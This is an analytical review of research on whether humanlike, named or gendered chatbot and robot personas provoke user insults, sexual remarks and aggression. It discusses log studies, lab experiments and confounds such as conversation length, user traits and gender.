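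In their 2023 logs, Zeng and colleagues found that users were more likely to send a hostile message when the assistant had just apologised. This held for 20 of 23 models, and it remained true after the researchers excluded replies in which the assistant had refused a request. Apologising is one of the 17 humanlike behaviours in Karami and colleagues' scheme, but Zeng and colleagues did not rate how humanlike each model was.

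Even here, a third factor could be responsible. An assistant usually apologises because it has made a mistake or the user has complained. The mistake may cause both the apology and the user's anger. Removing the apology would then not remove the anger.

Across 24 models, however, those that apologised more often received less hostility after their replies (correlation −0.47). Zeng and colleagues suggest that models with more safety training both apologise more and attract less hostility. A designer could therefore use the same log to conclude that apologies provoke users, by comparing within conversations, or that they calm users, by comparing models. Neither comparison shows what would happen if the same model apologised less.

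### Conversation length and heavy use

Long conversations contain more of almost everything, so comparing totals can make abuse and humanlike replies look related when they are not. In a hypothetical set of conversations, half have 10 user messages and half have 50. In both groups, 2% of the user's messages are abusive and 10% of the chatbot's replies contain a joke, a feeling or some other humanlike touch. The long conversations average one abusive message and five humanlike replies, while the short ones average 0.2 abusive messages and one humanlike reply. Comparing totals would show five times as much abuse in the conversations with more humanlike replies, even though every message was equally likely to be abusive.

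The standard correction in Poisson regression is to add the logarithm of the number of user messages to the right-hand side of the equation, so that the model estimates abuse per message instead of per conversation. In the imaginary example, the association would then disappear.

Counting abuse per message assumes that every message is equally likely to be abusive, but in Zeng and colleagues' logs insults and threats became more common as conversations went on. If users also get more personal over time, and the chatbot's replies follow, longer conversations will still seem more humanlike and have more abuse per message. Comparing messages at the same point in conversations, such as all the tenth messages, would help.

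Humanlike chatbots may also attract more abuse because they keep people talking longer, and some users might become abusive in the extra time. Measuring abuse per message removes much of this effect. That makes sense for a researcher asking whether humanlike replies provoke users, but not for a company that wants to know how much abuse to expect.

Frequent use creates a similar problem in surveys. People who use a chatbot more often have more chances to swear while talking to it. Frequent use may also make the chatbot seem more human, or people may use it often because it already seemed human. A survey would need to measure offensive language per conversation, or at least compare people who use chatbots equally often. Even then, each person answers both questions at the same sitting, and someone willing to admit to swearing may also be more willing to admit to thinking of a chatbot as a person.

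### Which users are abusive

A user trait can create a false link between humanlikeness and abuse if it affects both. For example, hostile people might insult any chatbot. If they also preferred humanlike ones, those chatbots would receive more abuse even though their humanlikeness didn't cause it.

There is some direct evidence for general hostility. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela, 2018) examined messages sent to the Twitter accounts of two humanlike robots, Bina48 and Sophia. The researchers selected 20 people who had abused one of the robots and 20 who had written to one without abuse, then coded 50 tweets by each person from around the same time. They counted dehumanising tweets as abusive, including those with sexual objectification, racism, insults or threats.

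The people who had abused a robot were abusive in 15% of these tweets, compared with 3% for the others. The difference was 1.07 standard deviations, which is large, though 40 people are too few to measure it precisely. Abuse of robots therefore seems to partly reflect how some people behave anyway. But Strait and colleagues took half of the tweets from just before the message to the robot and half from just after, so the abusive group may have been in a bad mood rather than being abusive in general. Tweets from a year earlier would help to distinguish between these explanations.

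Park and colleagues found that idealism, roughly the belief that one should always avoid harming others, also helped to explain who used offensive language. When asked how a chatbot should react to such language, idealists liked active intervention, while people high in relativism, who doubt that moral rules hold everywhere, liked reactive responses. A reply that suits one group of users may therefore annoy another.

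In a survey of 1,005 people by the German industry association Bitkom, 9% of men and 3% of women said they had insulted an AI chatbot (6% overall), according to heise online's *Men insult AI bots*. Men were also more likely than women to report flirting with a general assistant in the American poll that Fike described. Both gaps come from self-reports, so they may partly reflect how willing men and women are to admit this behavior.

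The overall level of reported abuse varies far more between surveys than between men and women. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* describes a survey by Tidio, a company that sells chatbots, in which most people had sworn at a chatbot at least once. Swearing at a chatbot out of frustration is milder than insulting it, and Tidio's respondents may not resemble Bitkom's, so a designer would learn almost nothing by comparing two products using a different survey for each.

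The evidence on age is thinner. Strait and colleagues cite an educational deployment in which nearly 40% of students abused a virtual agent, often in sexual terms, but there was no adult group for comparison. In *You Just Said*, Park, Song and Kim (2026) had people debate an AI aloud and repeated users' toxic remarks back to them. This made people more aware of their language and led them to change it, in ways that differed with age. The result is evidence that people of different ages respond differently to correction, but it doesn't show that young people are more abusive. Impulsivity may also matter, at least when a chatbot makes mistakes.

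Gender could create a false link between perceived humanness and abuse because it may affect both. It was correlated with reported abuse in the Bitkom survey. Chin and Yi found that gender, a computing-related degree and a general tendency to see human qualities in things all affected how users judged their chatbot's capabilities. Surveys of perceived humanness and abuse should therefore adjust for these three factors and for how often people use chatbots.

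### Why products attract different amounts of abuse

Comparing an existing humanlike chatbot with a plain one can't easily show whether humanlikeness attracts abuse, because the two usually have different users. *She's Like a Person but Better* found that heavy users of the companion chatbot Replika viewed AI more positively than heavy users of ChatGPT, who were more cautious. Lee (2021) reported in *The Korea Times* that Lee Luda, a South Korean start-up's chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, drew more than 750,000 users in its first three weeks. Over 80% of them were teenagers, a very different audience from the one a bank's chatbot would have.

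A difference in even one user trait, such as gender, can produce a sizeable gap in abuse between chatbots. Suppose the Bitkom rates of 9% for men and 3% for women apply to every chatbot regardless of persona. If 80% of one product's users are men, 7.8% of its users will have insulted it. If 30% of another product's users are men, the figure is 4.8%. The first product's rate is over 60% higher, even though persona has no effect in this example. An analyst can correct for gender by comparing men with men and women with women, but correcting for antisocial traits is harder because operators rarely know how antisocial their users are.

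Zeng and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a user for harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% for claude-1 to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model. To find out whether the models' replies had provoked the flagged messages, the researchers separated users' opening messages, which came before any reply, from later ones.

The rates ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% for opening messages, a 36-fold difference, but only from 0.34% to 2.26% for messages that followed a reply, about a sevenfold difference. Some of the difference in opening messages came from people pasting in the same prompts. Removing the duplicates reduced it to about 15-fold, still twice the difference for later messages. Zeng and colleagues concluded that most of the variation came from the kinds of user each model attracted. The same users might also have chosen different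 prompts for different models, and the log data are not enough to rule this out.

Most of the moderation tool's harassment flags marked requests for toxic text, so these figures reflect who uses each model more than how much abuse it receives. People who want such text may well seek out a model with few safeguards, and the choice of model may matter less to people who want to insult a machine.

Separating opening messages from later ones also needs care when two products have different personas. The chatbot's replies can't affect a user's opening message, but its name, face or product description can. The models in this log appeared under technical names, but users of a deployed assistant may see a woman's name and portrait before they type anything. A sexual remark in the first message could then be a response to the persona.

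A chatbot's design partly determines who uses it. If a flirtatious persona attracts users who make sexual remarks to any chatbot, the company will receive more such remarks even if the persona changes nobody's behaviour. An experiment that randomly assigns existing users to different personas removes this difference in audience, so it can show whether a persona provokes abuse, but it doesn't measure the extra abuse from users the persona attracts.

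## What experiments show about humanlikeness and aggression

Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023), in *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents*, ran the most direct tests of whether a humanlike chatbot attracts more abuse. They built two versions of a customer service chatbot and gave each participant one. According to *Stupid computer!* (2024), an account from Brendel's university, TU Dresden, the humanlike version had a name, a gender and a picture, gave very friendly answers, and used emojis to reinforce its messages. The neutral version had none of these features. The researchers expected people to be less aggressive toward the humanlike one.

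### When the chatbot works and when it fails

In the first experiment, 175 people used a chatbot that made no errors. The humanlike version caused no more frustration or aggression than the neutral one. This counts against the idea that humanlikeness alone attracts insults.

This result is fairly weak evidence, because people who volunteer for a study and get what they asked for have little reason to swear. Even if none of the roughly 88 people who used the humanlike version had been abusive, the true rate could still have been about 3%, which would be a lot of abuse for a company with a million customers. The experiment also leaves out people who open a chatbot to provoke it.

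In the second experiment, which had 201 participants, both versions of the chatbot made a series of errors. Frustration with the errors made participants more aggressive, especially the impulsive ones. An earlier paper, *F*** You!* (Riquel, Brendel and colleagues, 2021), apparently describes the same experiment, so the two papers are best treated as one piece of evidence. The earlier paper adds that highly impulsive users tended to insult the chatbot severely when it made a mistake.

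Together, the two experiments suggest that a humanlike design matters mainly when the chatbot fails. But they were separate studies, so people weren't randomly assigned to a working or a failing chatbot, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. A single experiment with four groups, combining each persona with a working and a failing chatbot, would be a better test.

### Three pathways from humanness to aggression

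In the experiment where the chatbot made errors, Brendel and colleagues found that perceived humanness influenced aggression in three ways. It directly increased people's frustration with the errors, but it also made them more satisfied with the service, which reduced their frustration. Once people were frustrated, it made them less likely to use highly offensive words.

Perceived humanness directly increases frustration but also reduces it by increasing satisfaction, so the net effect depends on which effect is larger. Suppose users rate all three on seven-point scales, and each extra point of humanness directly adds 0.3 points of frustration and 0.4 points of satisfaction. If each point of satisfaction removes half a point of frustration, the added satisfaction removes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points, and frustration rises by 0.1 points overall. If humanness added 0.8 points of satisfaction instead,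 the added satisfaction would remove 0.4 points, and frustration would fall by 0.1 points overall. A humanlike persona could therefore increase frustration in one product and reduce it in another.

Because of the effect on language, a humanlike persona can appear to increase or reduce abuse, depending on what is counted. Imagine that 1,000 people use each persona. The neutral one receives abuse from 100 of them, 50 of whom use highly offensive words. The humanlike one frustrates people slightly more and receives abuse from 110, but only 33 use highly offensive words. A company would conclude that the humanlike persona had increased abuse by 10% if it counted everyone who was abusive, but that it had cut abuse by about a third if it counted only those who used highly offensive words.

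The evidence for milder language may come from very few people. Brendel and colleagues estimate that about 10% of users are aggressive toward such chatbots, which would be around 20 of the 201 participants. Suppose ten of these aggressive users had used each version, and five chose highly offensive words with the neutral chatbot, compared with two with the humanlike one. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time.

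### What the mediation analysis can establish

The mediation analysis estimates how much of the effect on frustration occurs through changes in satisfaction and treats the rest as direct. Random assignment makes it fair to compare the two groups' average frustration, but it doesn't justify splitting the effect this way, because the experiment didn't randomly assign satisfaction.

This can make nonexistent pathways appear real. In an invented example, a humanlike persona raises users' satisfaction by one point but doesn't affect their frustration. A good mood raises satisfaction by one point and lowers frustration by one point.

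| Persona | User's mood | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Bad | 3 | 5 |
| Neutral | Good | 4 | 4 |
| Humanlike | Bad | 4 | 5 |
| Humanlike | Good | 5 | 4 |

The humanlike persona changes no one's frustration in this example, so average frustration is 4.5 with either persona if each row contains the same number of users. But the analysis estimates the direct effect by comparing users who are equally satisfied. Among those with a satisfaction of 4, frustration is 4 with the neutral persona and 5 with the humanlike one. The analysis therefore reports two strong, opposite effects: the humanlike persona directly adds a point of frustration, and it removes a point by raising satisfaction, since more satisfied users are less frustrated.

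Brendel and colleagues found the same pattern of signs and called humanlike design "a double-edged sword". Users' moods or patience could produce a similar result, though the pathways may well be real. The analysis also starts from users' ratings of the chatbot's humanness. Frustration may lower those ratings, much as users in Chin and Yi's study thought less of their chatbot after swearing at it.

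The humanlike version also differed from the neutral one in several ways at once, so the 2023 results don't show which feature a designer should remove. Emojis and a cheerful tone might be irritating when a chatbot keeps getting things wrong, while a name and picture might do no harm. An earlier experiment, *You are an Idiot!* (Brendel, Greve and colleagues, 2020), did vary how a failing chatbot communicated. TU Dresden quotes Brendel advising developers to think carefully about each humanlike feature.

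### Angry customers and humanlike service chatbots

In one of their four experiments on angry customers, Crolic and colleagues tested the role of satisfaction by controlling whether the chatbot solved the user's problem. Participants read a story about buying a camera for a trip. In the version meant to make them angry, the company put them on hold and passed them from one representative to another. Participants then had a simulated chat, partly through drop-down menus, with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant". Jamie called itself "I" and usually had a face, which the researchers chose to look neither male nor female.

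Angry participants gave Jamie an average of 2.09 stars out of five and the plain chatbot 2.58. Those who had read a neutral story rated Jamie slightly higher than the plain chatbot, but the difference could easily have been chance. In a parallel study that used a sad story, Jamie averaged 2.53 stars and the plain chatbot 1.90, so the harm seems to be specific to anger.

In the experiment that varied the outcome, all participants read an angry story. When the chat ended without a clear answer, those who had talked to Jamie rated the company 4.28 out of seven, compared with 5.06 for those who had used the plain chatbot. Those who had talked to Jamie without a face rated it 4.69, but the difference from either of the other groups could have been chance. When the chatbot solved the problem, the persona made no difference. This fits the view that humanlike cues do harm only after a failure, although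 the test of whether the persona's effect depended on the outcome fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The remaining experiments were about expectations. Before the chat, participants expected more of Jamie than of the plain chatbot (5.50 against 4.94 out of seven). Afterwards they rated the two about equally, so Jamie had disappointed them more. In the last experiment, some participants first read a warning that the chatbot was "just a bot" and that they shouldn't get their hopes too high. The warning removed the gap in expectations, which also removed the damage to the company's reputation. Adding such a warning is a smaller change for a designer than giving up the persona.

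Crolic and colleagues measured star ratings, opinions of the company and intentions to buy, none of which is abuse. The participants were also angry about events in a story.

Their analysis of real customers comes a little closer. It covered 461,689 sessions with a telecommunications company's chatbot, which had a young woman's name and cartoon portrait. The researchers measured anger with a word list and used the number of times a customer typed the chatbot's name as a sign of treating it as human. In one version of the analysis, customers who used the name more were more likely to be angry. However, people often use a name when telling someone off, so the anger may have come first, and it may have been directed at the company rather than the chatbot.

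The experiments in *When chatbots cause trouble* point the other way. Participants dealt with failed restaurant reservations and medical appointments, and they avoided the brand more after a failure by a virtual agent than after one by a human. The difference was larger when the chatbot was not humanlike. Mood may explain why these results differ from those of Crolic and colleagues. If these customers were not angry when the chat began, they resemble the participants in Crolic and colleagues' neutral and sad conditions, who didn't judge Jamie more harshly for its persona.

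### Perceived minds and harm to robots

Experiments on robots have paid more attention to what people think they are harming. *Mindless Robots get Bullied* linked verbal abuse of a virtual robot to seeing less mind in it, not to how humanlike it was. The researchers varied the robot's humanlikeness and used a power prime, a task designed to make people feel powerful. Such a task might ask them to recall a time when they had control over someone else. Because power can lead people to see others as less than fully human, the researchers expected powerful participants to attribute less mind to the robot, but the participants did not. More surprisingly, the less humanlike robot received significantly less abuse when participants had done the power task.

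The robot may have made people uneasy, and feeling powerful may have removed their reason to retaliate. But this doesn't explain why aggression fell only toward the less humanlike robot. At face value, the result suggests that people who feel in control treat a humanlike robot more harshly than a plain one. That would matter for assistants, which exist to take orders, and it would fit De Angeli and Carpenter's picture of users as masters. But the result is a single unexpected difference among four groups, which is too little evidence to guide the design of a persona.

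The link between perceived mind and abuse was only a correlation. *Pay Them No Mind* (Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, 2021) reports two experiments that changed people's beliefs about a robot's mind to see whether they treated it differently. In the first, 193 people read about someone mistreating a robot, for example by insulting it or switching it off against its wishes. Some read that the robot could think and feel, and others that it only appeared to. The robot responded emotionally, unemotionally or not at all.

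People condemned the mistreatment slightly more if they had read that the robot had a mind (3.27 against 2.96 on a seven-point scale). The robot's response also seemed to matter, though even the largest gap, between no response (2.86) and an emotional one (3.29), narrowly missed statistical significance. An unemotional protest may have raised condemnation almost as much, in which case people were reacting to the objection itself rather than to any sign of feeling.

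The second experiment tested behaviour. Sixty-seven people spent ten minutes with Vector, a palm-sized toy robot that chirps and has expressive eyes, and tried commands that included calling it a bad robot. Each person then chose one of four reviews to display beside Vector at a public open day. Two of the reviews were condescending, including one that praised Vector for acting as if "he knows his place". Participants who had read that Vector could think and feel were no less likely to choose a condescending review. When asked about mistreatment afterwards, though, they again condemned it more than the others did.

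If perceiving a mind in a robot protected it from abuse, leading people to see more of a mind in Vector should have reduced the abuse. It didn't, which makes it more plausible that the earlier correlation had another cause, such as people playing down a robot's mind after insulting it. But the experiment was a weak test because, in a pilot study, describing the robot as thinking and feeling raised people's ratings of its mental capacities only from 1.90 to 2.64 out of five. They still thought it more incapable than capable.

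The reviews are also a doubtful measure of abuse. People who condemned mistreatment more strongly were more likely to choose a condescending review. Keijsers and colleagues suggest that protecting a robot from harm and treating it with respect may be separate matters, as they can be with pets. A simpler explanation may be that people who were fond of Vector both liked one of the condescending reviews and objected to anyone hurting the robot. That review called Vector "adorable", and pilot raters had put the review near the middle of the scale for condescension.

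Other robot studies that Keijsers and colleagues review have equally mixed results. In one study, people were less likely to insist that a small humanoid robot knock down its own tower when it protested emotionally than when it stayed silent. In another, people hesitated longer to switch off a protesting robot if it had shown no social behaviour earlier. In interviews with children who had abused a robot in a shopping mall, most saw it as more like a human than a machine, and about half thought it could perceive its surroundings.

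### Shocking and smashing robots

Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim. In Milgram's experiment, participants believed they were giving another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The robot moved its arms, showed emotion on its face and begged the participant to stop. All 20 participants in the robot version continued to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the version of Milgram's study that Bartneck and Hu copied.

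People evidently have fewer scruples about shocking a robot than a person, even when the robot pleads with them. But the comparison group came from another country and another decade, and since everyone gave the robot the maximum shock, the experiment couldn't detect any differences between participants. It also compared a robot with a human, so it gives little evidence on whether a more humanlike robot would be treated better than a plainer one. Bartneck and Hu mention a more directly relevant version by Slater and colleagues. In that version, 17 of the 23 participants who could see the virtual character they were shocking gave the maximum shock, compared with all of those who couldn't see it.

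In their second experiment, Bartneck and Hu told 25 students to kill a small crawling robot with a hammer. They had adjusted the sensors so that some robots followed a flashlight well and others badly. The "stupid" robots received about three times as many blows but didn't end up in significantly more pieces, so the students may have hit the clever ones harder. Some may have intended a quick, merciful death. A camera fault prevented the researchers from measuring how long people hesitated. The clever robots were also no more humanlike than the stupid ones, since both looked like insects.

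Experiments with physical robots can help test whether seeing a mind in a machine makes people reluctant to hurt it, but they can't show how often people will insult a text chatbot. In these experiments, participants were told to shock the robot or hit it with a hammer, while people who abuse a chatbot usually do so unprompted. Participants may also spare a robot just because it is expensive and belongs to someone. Keijsers and colleagues note that a physical robot tends to have a stronger social presence than one on a screen. If so, any protection from seeming to have a mind should be weaker in text chats, where users also type in private and can't break anything.

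### Experiments with newer AI systems

Zeng and colleagues observe that research on the abuse of conversational agents has mostly relied on small laboratory collections that predate language-model assistants. More recent experiments have measured politeness and cooperation instead. In *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) randomly assigned 1,684 people to complete a series of text tasks with a conversational AI system that had no icon, a robot icon or a human face.

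*No Universal Courtesy* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which users' politeness to a text-based AI system declined over time, recovered briefly at the start of a second task, and declined again. Politeness lasted longer when the system's icon suggested a person, especially when it showed a human face. This is the clearest randomised evidence that a humanlike cue improves how people address such a system. It is also useful to designers because the researchers changed only the icon, whereas Brendel and colleagues changed many features together. The experiment ran between May and July 2024 with a single unnamed model, so users of current assistants may react differently.

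More politeness does not necessarily mean less abuse. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified how users addressed the AI in 250,000 conversations. It rated 81.5% as blunt, meaning terse commands without softening, and 5.6% as polite. Another 0.9% were rude, a category that covered dismissive, condescending, hostile and demeaning language. A human face could lead many blunt users to say "please" without affecting the few who are rude. If 0.9% of participants were rude, each of the three groups in the experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues would have contained only about five rude people, too few to detect a change.

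Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied how people treat a partner when money is at stake. In a large preregistered experiment, people playing two-player economic games were less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT made the other player's decisions. Their behaviour didn't get worse when they were unsure whether they were dealing with a human or ChatGPT, so the mere possibility of a human partner may be enough to keep people considerate. However, a human player stood to gain or lose even when ChatGPT made the decisions, which isn't true when someone insults an assistant. To use this effect, a company would also have to leave its customers unsure whether they were talking to a machine.

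### How the rival predictions fare

The expectation account has the most support. On this account, a humanlike persona matters when a chatbot fails and makes little difference otherwise. Brendel and colleagues found roughly this pattern for frustration, as did Crolic and colleagues for opinions of the company. Neither group established that a humanlike persona increases the total number of insults after a failure. The increase in frustration might be too small to produce many more insults, or greater satisfaction might offset it.

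Some evidence also supports the idea that social norms carry over to chatbots. People used fewer highly offensive words with a chatbot that seemed more human, and they stayed polite for longer with one that had a human face. A norm against swearing at people could explain both results, even if users didn't believe the chatbot had feelings.

The evidence for moral concern as an explanation is weaker. Telling people that a robot can feel changes what they say is acceptable, but there is little evidence that it changes what they do. The experiment with an error-free chatbot, the only direct test of whether a humanlike target makes insults more rewarding, did not support that idea either. The idea may still be true of people who set out to torment chatbots, because a customer service study like this one is unlikely to include them.

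The experiments barely test the two remaining explanations, disinhibition and users' wish to assert their superiority, and they include almost nothing on sexual advances. They measured swearing, insults, ratings, shocks and politeness, so the Cleverbot correlation is still the best evidence that humanlike behaviour attracts sexual comments. A customer complaining about a broken camera has little reason to flirt, and Crolic and colleagues deliberately made Jamie gender-neutral. That was sensible in a study of anger, but it removed one of the cues most likely to prompt a sexual remark.

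## Choosing a name, gender, face and voice

A chatbot with a name, a face or a voice usually has a gender too, and several studies have found that female chatbots receive more sexual remarks than male ones. Most of this evidence comes from scripted chatbots that predate large language models. Newer experiments on gender mostly measure ratings or cooperation, so they can't show whether giving a current assistant a woman's name attracts more sexual remarks.

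### Female, male and robot chatterbots

Brahnam and De Angeli (2012), in *Gender Affordances of Conversational Agents*, analysed logs of conversations with nine chatbots. Six had a visible human body (three female, three male), two had no body (one female, one male), and one appeared as a robot. They compiled a dictionary of English sexual slang and derogatory terms to help analyse what users typed. The female chatbots attracted more implicit and explicit sexual attention, more swear words and more negative stereotyping.

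Gender affected the style of these conversations more than their subject matter. *The Impact of Pedagogical Agents' Gender on Academic Learning*, a review of 59 articles by Armando, Ochs and Régner (2022), reports that the characters' apparent age also affected the subject matter. Users talked more about jobs, achievements and money with the older, formally dressed characters, and more with the older man than with the older woman. But the gender gap in abuse appeared even between the two child characters, which suggests that users were not just reacting to adult women designed to look attractive.

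An earlier study, De Angeli and Brahnam's *Sex stereotypes and conversational agents* (2006), compared a female, a male and a robot persona. Armando and colleagues report that the female persona received rape threats and several violent sexual propositions. The male persona received only a few propositions, none of them violent, and the other sexual comments in its conversations were about its fictional girlfriend. Counting sexual messages alone would miss this difference in how threatening they were.

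Counting words from a dictionary could make the gender gap look too small or too large. A sexual remark about the male character's girlfriend would add to the male total, even though the character was not the target. But English has many insults that people use mainly against women, so a dictionary that includes them may capture a larger share of the hostility toward a female chatterbot than toward a male one.

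Brahnam and De Angeli also concluded that giving a chatterbot any gender makes users less inhibited. If so, even a male persona carries some risk. But eight of their nine chatterbots were male or female, so the conclusion seems to depend on a single robot. The robot was also the only character with a nonhuman body, and users could have behaved better toward it because of its body or because it had no gender.

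The logs also don't separate the effect of a name from that of a face. *Gender Bias and Conversational Agents* describes a female chatterbot, Kathy, which received more comments on its appearance, more swearing and more explicit sexual demands than a chatterbot with a male avatar. But Kathy had both a woman's name and a female body. In *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents* (De Angeli, 2009), harassment seems to be frequent whenever a chatbot has a humanlike female body, but this doesn't show what effect a woman's name would have by itself.

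Differences in who used each chatterbot could also explain part of the gap. If users could choose which chatterbot to talk to, those who wanted a sexual conversation may have chosen the female ones.

### Pupils and virtual teaching characters

Silvervarg and colleagues (2012) compared how 33 Swedish pupils aged 13 to 14, the number left after exclusions, treated a female, a male and an androgynous character. The female character received more abuse than the male one (p = 0.040). The androgynous character received an amount between the two that did not differ significantly from either.

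This result is weak support for the gender gap. Three characters allow three pairwise comparisons, so even if gender made no difference, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 could be as high as about 14%. The usual correction lowers the threshold to 0.017 (0.05 divided by three), which this result does not meet. The correction would be unnecessary if the researchers had planned to compare only the female and male characters, as the earlier chatterbot studies gave them reason to do. The result for the androgynous character is even less certain because there were only about 11 pupils per character.

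The researchers excluded three extremely abusive pupils from the analysis. This prevents a few people from determining the result, but it means the study compares how ordinary pupils treated the characters, not the total abuse each character received. The groups are so small that even one such pupil could reverse the result, so analysing the data both with and without the three would show how much the result depends on them.

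Veletsianos and colleagues (2008) studied conversations between 59 adolescents and a female virtual tutor. De Angeli cites their study as evidence that harassment is common when a chatbot has a female body. But without a male or neutral tutor for comparison, the study can't show that the tutor's gender caused the harassment. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* cites the same study for a different point, that people who insult and provoke AI agents may be doing so playfully. Teenagers might tease any new virtual tutor, especially with classmates nearby.

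### Separating gender from humanlikeness

Humanlike chatbots are often female, so comparisons with plain chatbots often vary gender as well as humanlikeness. *Are Female Chatbots More Empathic?* (Jung and Bozzon, 2023) cites an analysis of 1,375 chatbots in which about 77% were female by default or could only be female. It also describes research by Borau and colleagues, who found that people judged female bots to be warmer and more human than male ones. *Re/framing virtual conversational partners* argues that designers have come to link believability with gender and have relied on stereotypes for how their characters look and what they say.

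This can mislead a designer. For example, a company might randomly assign users to one of three personas and record how many make a sexual remark.

| Persona | Users who make a sexual remark |
|---|---|
| "Support Assistant", with a robot icon | 2% |
| "Daniel", with a man's face | 3% |
| "Emma", with a woman's face | 9% |

Emma's rate is seven percentage points higher than Support Assistant's, while Daniel's is only one point higher. Both Emma and Daniel have a human name and face, so the other six points reflect the difference between them. If the company had tested only Emma and Support Assistant, it might have attributed all seven points to the human name and face.

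Even this comparison doesn't fully separate the two influences. If users see Emma as more human than Daniel, some of those six points could still come from perceived humanness. The company could investigate further with a chatty and a terse version of each persona. If chattiness increased sexual remarks to Emma but not to Daniel, humanlike behaviour would matter mainly when combined with a female identity.

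The same problem affects some of the research on aggression. In their experiments, Brendel and colleagues gave the humanlike chatbot a gender as well as a name and a picture, so any effect of the persona could be partly an effect of gender. Crolic and colleagues avoided this by making Jamie's face look neither male nor female. The Cleverbot study reduces the problem by comparing only conversations people had with one product, but Cleverbot may have claimed to be a woman in some of them and a man in others.

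Gender could also affect sexual remarks and anger differently. *The design of neutrality* (Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026) describes a simulated-shop study by Ye and colleagues (2020) in which people penalised male robots more severely than female ones for mistakes, particularly when the robots looked more human. A female assistant could therefore receive more sexual remarks but more forgiveness when it fails. A company that combined sexual and angry messages into one abuse rate might see no difference between its female and male personas.

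Gender alone can't predict how the public will treat a chatbot. Jung and Bozzon contrast two Microsoft chatbots that people could perceive as female. Xiaoice, which Microsoft marketed as a "sympathetic ear", gained millions of monthly users, while Tay, which introduced itself as an "AI with zero chill", attracted so many trolls that Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours. The two had different audiences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-description.

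### Faces, names and voices

Reina and colleagues showed 359 men, women and non-binary people nine computer-generated faces, without names, voices or conversation. Three faces looked masculine, three feminine and three neutral. Participants rated each face on qualities such as likeability, agency and attractiveness, and on how willing they would be to interact with it. The gender of the face alone made no significant difference. Participants' own gender and their attitudes toward men and women mattered more.

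This suggests that a small portrait may do little to activate gender stereotypes. It doesn't show that users won't make sexual remarks to a character with a woman's face, because rating a picture for a study is very different from talking to a character in private. The faces also came from a set already tested for how masculine or feminine they looked. De Angeli notes that designers put more effort into making female characters attractive and realistic, so the female and male avatars in real products may differ in more than gender.

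A chatbot without a face or name can still seem gendered. *It seemed like an annoying woman* (Vanderlyn et al., 2021) found that a text chatbot's language style affected how human it seemed and how users projected gender onto it. If an assistant writes in a very emotional style, some users may imagine a woman even though the product never mentions one.

Voices are even harder to make genderless, because pitch alone can suggest a gender. *How Can I Help You?* (Pinelli, Sarda and Bry, 2023) describes work by Nass and colleagues in which people associated a high-pitched synthetic voice with a female computer and a low-pitched one with a male computer. But the effect may depend on what the voice belongs to. Reina and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving the small humanoid robot NAO a male, female or neutral voice made no significant difference to users' attitudes. The researchers suggested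 that NAO didn't look human enough for users to expect a gender.

Many experiments on voice gender measure trust or acceptance, not abuse. *Do Men Have No Need for "Feminist" Artificial Intelligence?* tested four videos of an AI finance coach, varying the coach's voice and how independently it made decisions. It measured whether the coach met people's psychological needs and whether they intended to use it. Such a study can help a company choose a voice customers will accept, but customers who like a voice may still make sexual remarks to it.

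A company comparing how much abuse different voices attract also needs a detector that works on abuse aimed at assistants. UKRI's *Designing conversational assistants to reduce gender bias* reports that this abuse contains more sexual aggression than abuse on social media, so detectors trained on social media data perform poorly on it. Such a detector could miss the sexual abuse that a female voice attracts, making that voice look as safe as a male one.

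### Gender labels in a game of cooperation

*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024), published in the journal iScience in December 2025, reports one of the larger recent experiments on gendered AI. In it, 402 people in the UK played the Prisoner's Dilemma online for points worth real money. Two players each decide whether to cooperate without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperated, each earned 70 points, and if neither did, each earned 30. A player who refused to cooperate with a cooperative partner earned 100.

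Each participant played one round with each of eight partners. A label described the partner as a human or a bot, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender, but a computer chose every partner's move at random. Participants also predicted what each partner would do, so the researchers could tell whether someone who refused to cooperate expected the partner to refuse too, or expected cooperation and took advantage of it. They called the second case exploitation.

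Among participants who refused to cooperate, exploitation was most common when the partner was a female bot. That rate depends partly on how often participants expected their partner to cooperate, so it may not mean that people are especially willing to take advantage of female AI. The table shows how often participants expected cooperation and how often they exploited it, calculated from the published percentages with human and bot partners combined.

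| Partner's label | Expected cooperation | Exploited, out of all rounds | Exploited, when they expected cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 73% | 20% | 28% |
| Male | 40% | 11% | 28% |
| Non-binary | 66% | 22% | 34% |
| No gender | 61% | 19% | 31% |

Participants exploited female partners almost twice as often as male ones, mainly because they expected women to cooperate far more often. When they expected cooperation, they exploited both at the same rate. Non-binary and genderless labels did not protect partners from exploitation.

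Bazazi and colleagues also suggest that giving AI a gender makes people more cooperative. They point out that their participants cooperated with bots almost as often as with humans (49% against 52%), while earlier studies of genderless AI found a larger gap. But their own data offer little support for this, since participants cooperated with bots that identified with no gender 48.5% of the time, more than with male bots (40.3%) though less than with female ones (55.0%).

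The experiment is good evidence that people apply gender stereotypes to a bot even when a label is the only sign of the bot's gender, but it doesn't show that the label would attract sexual remarks. Exploiting a partner in a game is very different from harassing a chatbot. The player earns money just by selecting an option, while a user who harasses a chatbot has to write a message and earns nothing. The motives may also differ, since a player exploits a partner who seems trustworthy, while a user may insult a chatbot out of contempt or for fun.

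### The case against female defaults

In 2019, UNESCO published *I'd Blush if I Could*, a report named after Siri's reply to a user who called it a "bitch". The report objected to the dominance of female assistants mainly because they reinforce an expectation that women should serve others rather than make decisions, and because, by replying meekly, they "model acceptance and tolerance of sexual harassment and verbal abuse" (quoted in the New Statesman, 2021).

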